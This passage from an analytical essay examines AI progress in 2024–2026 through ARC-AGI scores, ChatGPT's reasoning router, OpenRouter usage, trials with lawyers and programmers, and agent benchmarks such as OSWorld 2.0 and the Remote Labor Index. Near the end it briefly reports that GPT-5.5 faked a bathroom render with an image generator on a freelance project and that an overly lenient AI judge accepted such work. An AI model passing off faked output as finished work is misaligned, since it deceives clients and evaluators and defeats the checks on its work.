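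*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder set of puzzles, took this as a sign that progress required more than scaling up the older kind of deep learning. That is fair, since o3 owed its advantage to reasoning training and inference compute. In 2019, Chollet had speculated that a program able to solve the original puzzles at a human level could do a wide range of human work. The o3 preview came close to that level, but nobody reported that it could replace a wide range of workers.

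*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzle test, released in 2025. The winner of the public competition scored 24%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system by the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly improve its own solutions, scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. The best competition entries also proposed a solution, checked it and tried again, so extra deliberation still helped on the harder test.

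*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published in January, explains that the third version of ARC-AGI replaces static puzzles with interactive environments that are new to the system. The system must explore, remember, work out the goal and plan. The scoring compares how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. People could solve all the environments when ARC Prize released the test in March. The best score for a leading model was 0.5%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

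This gap closed quickly too. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, July 2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages its record of earlier moves. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, so its score is the one to compare with the earlier results. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

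The same model gained 37 points when the software around it changed. Since its training was the same in both runs, the difference probably comes from how well the system kept track of what it had learned about each environment. In the six-skill model, that is a separate skill from reasoning.

### Which restatements were fair

| Critic | Criterion | Stated before the result? | Follows from the earlier theory? |
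|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati | Plans in unfamiliar words | Yes, by 2023 | Yes |
| Kambhampati | Cost per problem | No, added with o1 | No |
| Chollet | ARC-AGI-2 | Only after o3 did well on the first version | Partly |
| Chollet | ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, months before release | Yes |
| LeCun | Planning with a learned world model | Yes, in 2022 | It is the earlier theory |
| Marcus | Combining networks with symbolic tools | Yes, in 2020 | It is the earlier theory |

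Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC-AGI-3 is a fair restatement of that definition, because it counts the actions someone needs in an unfamiliar environment, which measures efficiency much more directly than the original puzzles did. One model, Astra, has since scored more than half, even by the stricter measure, and ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI. If the next criterion comes only after a model has done well on this one, it will look more like ARC-AGI-2, where it is easier to justify suspecting that the goalposts were moved.

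Kambhampati's tests have held up better than his theory. He had stated the Mystery criterion early, and his theory that models do approximate retrieval predicted they would fail it, but o1-preview solved half the problems. His group then changed its description of the models, as a critic should. Its advice to pair a model with a reliable checker has held up well.

LeCun still supports the design he proposed in 2022, so he has not changed his standard. Models that correct themselves have weakened his claim that errors must accumulate in long answers. In the collapse that Koplow and colleagues found, the models went wrong within a single long calculation. This is not quite the collapse LeCun described, because every question supplied the correct earlier terms.

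The results with and without code are good evidence for Marcus's view that tools explain much of the recent progress, at least on exact calculations. In 2020 he had called for combining networks with symbolic tools. But he was wrong to predict that systems without explicit internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". He also expected developers to build much of the symbolic machinery and knowledge into the system, whereas today's models write the programs themselves and need only an ordinary interpreter to run them.

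## 2024–2026: whether people and firms got more use out of models that reason

In August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of people using reasoning models in ChatGPT on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, noted how few people had used the old menu to switch from the default, GPT-4o. Before GPT-5, most Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day, even though they were paying for access to these models, which did far better at mathematics and science.

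### The router and its removal

GPT-5 came with a router, a program that examined each question and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons first. The rise in use therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's choice of default and is weak evidence of what people wanted. Even with the router, 93% of free users got no answer from a reasoning model on a given day.

The router broke down for part of launch day, and Altman said, in a post that Willison also reproduced, that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. This is weak evidence that people noticed the loss of deliberation, because users had other complaints about GPT-5, including a colder personality, and Altman had an interest in blaming a temporary fault.

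On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically choosing between its fast and reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap plan then sold only in some regions. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote in its release note that the change was "to maximize choice", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

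The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's reporting on the decision. According to WIRED's unnamed source, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat. The Decoder and Gizmodo also point to cost, since reasoning takes more computation and these users pay little or nothing. All three reasons may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which would make sense if cost was the main reason, but subscribers may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait.

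Even if the delay drove people away, the reasoned answers may still have been better. Suppose a reasoning model takes a minute longer and raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 95%. Someone who always uses it waits an extra 20 minutes, on average, for each additional right answer. On harder questions, where it raises the chance from 20% to 80%, that wait is only 100 seconds. Most people probably ask more easy questions than hard ones. They also notice every wait but can't easily tell when a quick answer is wrong.

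Data on ChatGPT requests support this. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help accounts for only 4.6%. Sprague and colleagues had found that having a model write out its steps helps mostly with mathematics and other symbolic problems. They didn't test practical advice, and some of it, such as comparing two mortgages, involves calculation. Still, a typical ChatGPT request looks quite unlike the questions on which reasoning models improved most.

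### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has changed the controls several times since then:

| Date | Free and Go users | Paying users on higher plans |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The router chooses | The router chooses, or the user does |
| December 2025 | Fast model, with Thinking in a menu | The router remains |
| March 2026 | No change announced | Automatic switching moves into a settings menu |
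| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for the amount of thought |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notice, is the source for the March change. According to OpenAI's undated help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Go subscribers could send ten messages every five hours with Thinking turned on. In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and a button that makes the model think for longer, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Paying users now got both instant and reasoned answers from a single model.

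The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that the Think button only makes Luna, the smallest model in its family, reason for longer, whereas the old router could send a free user's question to a stronger model. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default, and The Decoder accepted that. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave answers with at least one factual error 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol 68% less often. Free users therefore got most of the improvement on that test. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from reasoning, and nobody outside the company has checked the results.

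The October models reduce the wait in another way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to it as it finds more. Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* reports that, on questions requiring a web search, the first words appear 44% sooner on average than with GPT-5.6 Instant. If this works well, people will no longer have to choose between an immediate answer and a considered one, although they may act on the first part before the model has finished.

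On 29 October, OpenAI updated its free model, GPT-6 Luna, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. On a set of health questions, its answers were about 12% shorter and its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

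Developers pay 10 cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $2 for Sol, according to Clubic, so OpenAI can offer Luna to free users far more cheaply than Sol. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that from December, paying users will have one allowance for both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, measured in tokens instead of messages. Instant chat won't count against it, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. The allowance will therefore ration deliberation, since subscribers who ask for a lot of thought will use it up faster.

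The number of people using ChatGPT did not track the arrival of reasoning either. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to Infobae. The Information put the number at 910 million in early 2026, short of the billion OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. Growth slowed after the release of GPT-5, which brought reasoning to many more people. OpenAI told investors that growth picked up again after two updates made the chatbot's tone warmer. OpenAI announced a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Clubic reported more than 1.2 billion for October.

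The slowdown could have had causes other than reasoning. OpenAI changed the model's personality at the same time, and a service with 700 or 800 million users has fewer people left to attract. But if a lack of deliberation had been holding ordinary users back, GPT-5 should have sped up growth. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have had it. Habit could explain this as easily as better reasoning could.

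### Over half of the tokens on OpenRouter

Developers who build software on language models took up reasoning models much faster. OpenRouter passes their requests to any of more than 300 models, so they can switch models easily. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens that OpenRouter had handled. The records included details such as the model used and the number of tokens, but not the text itself.

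| Measure | Earlier | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens handled by reasoning models | Negligible (early 2025) | Over 50% |
| Share of tokens used for programming | About 11% (early 2025) | Over 50% |
| Average input per request | About 1,500 tokens (early 2024) | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average output per request | About 150 tokens (early 2024) | About 400 tokens |

The first row counts every token that went into or came out of a reasoning model, including the user's documents and code, not just the tokens in which the model reasoned. In the last two rows, output makes up about 400 of every 6,400 tokens. Since output includes both the reasoning and the final answer, reasoning can be at most about 6% of the total.

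The share also rose because the companies changed what they sold. Aubakirova and colleagues note that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 all came out during the year with reasoning built in. Suppose a firm replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaves extended thinking off and sends the same requests as before. All of its tokens now count towards the reasoning models' share, although the new model reasons no more than the old one did. Many customers may just have wanted the best model available, so Aubakirova and colleagues claim too much when they call the share "a leading indicator of how users want to interact with AI systems".

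Counting tokens also gives heavy weight to programming. Coding requests often include more than 20,000 tokens of input, the same as 100 questions of 200 tokens each. A coding agent usually resends much of the same material at each step, so a job with 30 steps could use 600,000 tokens to make one small change. Token counts can therefore grow much faster than the amount of finished work. This is partly why programming can take up over half of OpenRouter's tokens but under 5% of ChatGPT's requests. The main reason is probably that the two services have different customers, and many ChatGPT subscribers now write code in Codex instead.

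The programming figures also have problems. OpenRouter sorted requests by topic using a sample of about 0.25%, and looked only at the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. According to the study, consistent labels began in May 2025, so its 11% for "early 2025" is an unreliable baseline.

Even with these reservations, the trend is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score. Most of these customers pay for each token and could have stayed with older, cheaper models, but over half of the traffic moved to reasoning models within a year. By the end of the period, the reasoning model with the most traffic was Grok Code Fast 1, from Elon Musk's xAI. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute its rise partly to competitive pricing. Developers apparently wanted reasoning models that were fast and cheap enough for agents that make many calls.

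### Two trials with law students

Usage figures can't show whether people did better work. Two trials with law students, one using GPT-4 and the other o1-preview, come closer to comparing a model that answers directly with one that deliberates.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first trial in the summer of 2023. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota were randomly assigned to do four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work with or without GPT-4. The students had several hours of training with the model, and the researchers graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

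| Task | Change in grade (4-point scale) | Change in time | Equivalent increase in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% | 32% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% | 47% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% | 27% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% | 13% |

GPT-4 made the students faster at every task but hardly changed the quality of their work. It helped least with the memo, in both speed and quality. The memo probably required the most legal analysis, so we would expect a model with weak reasoning to help least there.

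*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared two newer tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI, with no AI. Vincent AI is a legal assistant that looks up relevant legal sources and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), describes a design with 153 students in three groups. Each student did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, and the groups rotated so that every task had 51 students in each condition. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

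o1-preview and Vincent AI both significantly improved the quality of the students' work, and the gains in speed were roughly the same as with earlier models. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks. Schwarcz and colleagues put the significant gains at 50% to 130%, but another version of the *AI-Powered Lawyering* abstract, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives 34% to 140% for o1-preview and about 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. The effects were largest for complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint.

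Productivity here means the quality score divided by the minutes spent, so a large gain doesn't require a large improvement in quality. If a student's score rises from 4.0 to 4.4 while the time falls from 100 minutes to 70, productivity rises by 57%, from 0.040 to 0.063 points per minute, though the score is only 10% higher. The times are also less reliable than the grades, because the students reported their own times.

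In the two trials, a model that answered directly saved time, and one that reasoned also improved the work, most of all on complex tasks. This fits the diagnosis, but Vincent AI improved quality too, and it ran on GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. Something other than reasoning training can therefore produce such a gain, perhaps the retrieved sources, the better underlying model or the tool's built-in instructions. The trial had no group using plain GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much o1-preview's reasoning added to what an ordinary model of the same generation would have done. Noy and Zhang had also found that the first ChatGPT improved the quality of business writing, so a model can improve some kinds of work without long deliberation.

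The trials also differed in their tasks, students and grading scales, which is why Barry and colleagues say any comparison with the GPT-4 trial would be exploratory. They registered the study in December 2024, more than six weeks after the trial ended, so the registration gives less protection than usual against choosing the analysis to suit the results.

Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but their work contained some hallucinations, meaning invented cases or facts. Students who used Vincent AI made about as many such errors as those who used no AI. In the six-skill model, o1-preview mainly supplied reasoning and Vincent AI mainly supplied knowledge of the facts. A lawyer needs both, because a court won't accept a well-argued brief that cites a nonexistent case. Schwarcz and colleagues expect a combination to work better than either tool alone, although they did not test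 one.

### Programmers and other professionals

Trials with experienced programmers have given less encouraging results. In early 2025, METR asked open-source developers to do real tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Many used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so access to a reasoning model evidently didn't guarantee a gain. But we can't tell from this trial whether reasoning made the tools better or worse, because METR compared AI with no AI and the developers also used older models.

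METR's follow-up in 2026 suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, which would make the measured benefit too small. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become more useful to them, but the first trial had found that developers misjudge how much time AI saves, which weakens this evidence.

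The economist Ali Merali's 2025 experiments varied the quality of the model, which neither METR study did. Consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with models of different ages and sizes, and newer models saved them more time. The gains were larger in analytical work than in tasks where the model had to operate other software through several steps. This fits the idea that people become gradually more productive as models improve. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the newer models also had more training compute and better data.

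In Anthropic's early data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people turned on extended thinking most often for technical work such as programming and computing research, and also for some creative work, including video game design. Most of this is the kind of work where reasoning models do well on benchmarks. These choices suggest where people thought deliberation was worth the wait, but the data do not show whether it improved the results.

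### Lag, tools and price

Early in 2025, months after OpenAI released o1-preview, reasoning models still handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens. The time firms need to redesign their work around a new technology could plausibly explain slow adoption at a law firm, but much less plausibly among OpenRouter's customers. Aubakirova and colleagues report that good new open models gained significant use there within weeks of release. If o1 had abruptly made language models more useful for most of what these developers did, they would probably have switched to it just as quickly.

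Price is a better explanation for their delay. The first reasoning models were expensive to use, but companies released cheaper and faster ones during 2025. If price was the reason, deliberation was useful from the start but not yet worth the cost for most jobs. OpenAI's decision to stop routing free users' questions to reasoning models suggests that cost still limited its use at the end of 2025.

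Tools also contributed a lot to the growth of coding agents. An agent searches a project, edits files, runs tests and reads the results, and each step requires the model to call other software correctly. In early 2025, most of OpenRouter's traffic involving such calls went to GPT-4o mini and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Of these, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length, so developers were already giving models tools before reasoning models became common. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, on the same day in February 2025, so we can't tell from Claude Code's later growth whether people were paying for reasoning or tool use.

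Reasoning and tools probably make each other more useful. AutoGPT gave GPT-4 tools in 2023 and mostly failed, because small errors added up over a long job. A model that works out why a test failed can recover from many of those errors, but it needs a way to run the test. This would explain why use grew so much faster in programming than elsewhere, since programmers had both hard problems and the means to check the answers.

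Revenue is even harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both took in several times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, and much of Anthropic's growth came from programmers. But both companies were already growing very fast before they sold any reasoning model, so a steep rise after o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not by itself show a break in the trend. Revenue also depends on how many tokens a job takes. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens as a chat and the customer pays for each one, the seller's income can rise tenfold before the customer gains anything. Customers who gained nothing would presumably stop paying eventually, so several years of growth would be stronger evidence than one.

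## 2025–2026: what limited usefulness besides reasoning

Suppose a job takes ten hours, with four spent on reasoning and six on everything else, such as finding files, operating software and waiting for approval. If reasoning becomes ten times faster, those four hours shrink to 24 minutes and the whole job takes 6.4 hours, which is 1.56 times as fast. Even instant reasoning would leave the other six hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67. Computer engineers call this bound Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the time goes on a step that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

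1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

which approaches 1/(1 − p) as *s* grows.

The formula holds only if the steps happen one after another and the other steps take as long as before. Better reasoning can shorten or lengthen the time those other steps take. A model that plans well may need fewer steps in the software, while one that produces more work may leave its user with more to check. The formula also counts only time, so it leaves out the gain when a model completes a job it would previously have failed. The six-skill model describes that gain.

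### Reliability

METR's usual time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, but many users need a much higher success rate. The table below shows how long a task could be at higher success rates for a model with a 12-hour horizon, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The middle column uses METR's curve with its slope, β, set to 1. The last column assumes that a fatal error is equally likely in every hour of the task, so the chance of success halves with every additional 12 hours.

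| Success rate needed | Longest task, METR's curve | Longest task, constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, so the ratios matter more than the times. METR's 2025 paper found a similar ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

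How much a model's reliability matters depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the model's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the person redoes the task whenever the model fails. The model then saves 15 minutes on average at 50% success and 33 minutes at 80%. If checking takes 40 minutes, the person loses 10 minutes at 50% and saves 8 at 80%. At 99%, some users would stop checking and save nearly the full hour. Steady gains in reliability could therefore make a model suddenly more useful once people trust its results, though when they do depends on how much harm an unnoticed error would do.

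### Working in software

The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 computer tasks, which take people a median of about two minutes. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best model in the first evaluation completed 12.24% of them and people completed 72.36%. By July 2026, leading models scored above 85% on a repaired version.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 much longer tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires reading the policy, matching receipts to emails and bank charges, finding the employee's details in an old report, and responding to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. The grader checks each task's final result at an average of 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while the partial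 score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

The late-November leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* includes these results:

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, two runs at maximum effort | 31.4% and 44.3% | 68.3% and 77.7% |

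The leaderboard doesn't explain why the two Opus 5 runs differ. Steel.dev, which keeps its own tally, warns that an August update changed some tasks and their grading, so small differences between rows mean little. Companies also often advertise the partial score. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, which contains 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

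If Opus 4.8 had an independent 55% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would almost never pass all 27. Since it finished a fifth of the tasks, its errors must be concentrated in some of them. Models still failed longer tasks more often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The XLANG researchers found that agents could usually click and write code well enough. They more often failed because they forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

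Cost was also a problem. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or nearly $200 per completed task. Many people would do 1.6 hours of office work for less. Redwood Research's estimate that models cost about 3% of the human price therefore doesn't apply to this kind of work.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as paid freelance work. The projects, which included animations, floor plans, data analysis and audio editing, had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. For each project, three people compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

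At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The evaluators judged 46% of the agents' submissions poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. A submission could have several faults. One client had asked for an eight-minute video, and the agent delivered an eight-second one. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

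By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the score as 16.1%. Some of the rise came from a better set-up. The center now gives agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises each draft until it accepts one or the budget runs out. The center hasn't published figures for how much each change helped.

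Models did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer. A model might write a long program in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The main obstacle here therefore can't be errors that build up over a long job, though it may be in *OSWorld 2.0*.

Even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replace a freelancer, because the benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) review this benchmark and two others in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that a model can do a whole job.

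### Learning on the job

Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so in use it retains new information only in its prompt or in notes that other software saves for it. By contrast, a new employee who learns a firm's preferences in the first month still knows them in the sixth. If a manager has to spend 15 minutes explaining the background to a model for each of 200 tasks, the explanations take 50 hours.

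In June 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that a major reason large firms hadn't used language models to transform their work was that the models lacked some basic abilities, above all continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience. This made it hard to get ordinary human labour out of them. He rejected the usual explanation that managers were too set in their ways. He had spent over 100 hours trying to build small tools for his own show's post-production.

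In an essay reproduced as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But such training can still be useful in the meantime. Excel works the same way in every firm, so a developer has to teach it only once, whereas a firm's own habits are much harder to teach in advance.

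Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical about progress. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he replied that once the technology is ready and he works out how to make AI do something, "it's done". His answer works well for a task that stays the same, because someone can write the instructions once and reuse them, but less well for work whose requirements keep changing.

Direct measurements of continual learning are scarce. Snorkel AI's website lists a test of how much models improve over a series of related tasks, and its top three entries are runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Newer models lead most of the site's other tests, so this ability may not be improving along with the rest, or nobody may have submitted newer models to this one. *OSWorld 2.0* provides some evidence about memory within a single job. Agents often kept details only in their reasoning, which the system compressed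 as the job went on, so the exact figures from a receipt were gone by the time the agents needed them.

### From written code to released software

When a model finishes its part of the work, other people may still have to check it, approve it and put it to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain survives these steps. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who began using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Each generation of tools added to the number of commits, which are saved changes to the code:

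| Tools adopted | Cumulative increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Plus agents that work interactively | 140% |
| Plus agents that work autonomously | 180% |

But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports a 20% rise in releases and a 741% rise in lines of code. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Developers who adopt new tools may differ from others in ways that matching can't remove, which could make all of the increases look too large. But that wouldn't easily explain why the increase is so much smaller for releases than for code written.

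Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to replace the other. In the standard formula for such cases, output is

(a × A⁻³ + (1 − a) × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* and *H* are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels, and *a* is the weight of AI. If the weights are equal and human effort stays the same, tripling AI effort raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with −1 in place of both −3 and −1/3, and with equal weights it would allow output to double. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a very large increase in code could lead to a modest increase in releases.

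Code review is one of these bottlenecks, because each change a developer proposes normally needs a colleague's approval. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers on whether they used AI for review and how hard they found it to keep up with the volume. The results don't support the idea that AI review removes this difficulty. But the interviews suggest that developers may start using AI for review because they have too much to read, which would hide some of its benefit.

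The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to check the freelance projects automatically, calibrating it on older models. The judge was far too lenient on newer ones, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a render of a bathroom. To catch this, a judge would have to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the same software skills that the agents lack.

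Firms' earnings depend on still more steps. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, according to ITPro. ITPro says the share was the same a year earlier, whereas the previous report, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), gave 39%. By either figure, the share has not risen.

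This is weaker evidence of organisational limits than it may seem, because respondents estimated effects that few firms measure, and the share can stay flat while the firms that already benefit gain more. Adoption was also early. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 12% of the 1,719 respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, the most common use. We can't tell from the survey whether slow management or unreliable agents were responsible.

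### Reasoning failures under other names

Several of these limits could be failures of reasoning. An agent that reasoned more carefully might not forget a requirement or submit a claim without checking it.

Claude Opus 5's results support this. On *OSWorld 2.0*, it fully completed 19% and 22% of the tasks in two runs at low effort, and 31% and 44% in two runs at maximum effort. All four runs used the same model with the same kind of tools, so the improvement probably came from more deliberation. The benchmark has only about 100 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

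More effort did not help every model complete more tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from medium to maximum effort, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. A weaker model may use the extra thought to get further into tasks it still can't complete.

On the freelance projects, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same added tools. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, though Fable 5's budget was three times as large because its tokens cost more. The comparison suggests that a better model can relieve these limits without new tools. But Fable 5 may also have been better at vision or design, so we can't attribute the whole gain to reasoning.

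Other failures have little to do with reasoning, and more thought can make them worse. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up keeps moving. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. An agent that thinks for longer between screenshots will miss by more. A model also cannot learn a client's unwritten preference by thinking longer, although a good reasoner may realise that it should ask. When a team is waiting for a colleague to approve a change, a better model helps only if the change becomes easier to review or the team comes to trust the model enough to skip the review.

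### Whether later gains came all at once

Removing one of these limits may bring only a modest overall gain, because the others remain. The nearest example is the move from autocomplete to interactive coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. With that move, the cumulative increase in commits went from 40% to 140%. But even after autonomous agents had raised commits further, releases were up by only 30%. The tools had removed the limit on writing code, and developers then ran into the limits on reviewing and releasing it.

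Something similar happened with computer use. Models' scores on the original OSWorld rose from 12% to over 85%, but many of the same abilities were not enough for tasks that take a person an hour or two. The best listed score for fully completing these longer tasks roughly doubled between June and November 2026, though more than half of the tasks were still left unfinished.

Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually too. He compared it to learning from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving years later. He thought companies would release a first version within a year, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. If so, the first company to make progress wouldn't suddenly pull far ahead.

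For a single task, the change can still be abrupt. The scores on the freelance projects correspond to about 6 successes out of 240 in October 2025 and 38 in July 2026. Results on the 32 or so additional projects would have gone from unacceptable to acceptable within nine months. Clients with any of the 202 projects that still failed would have had to hire someone.
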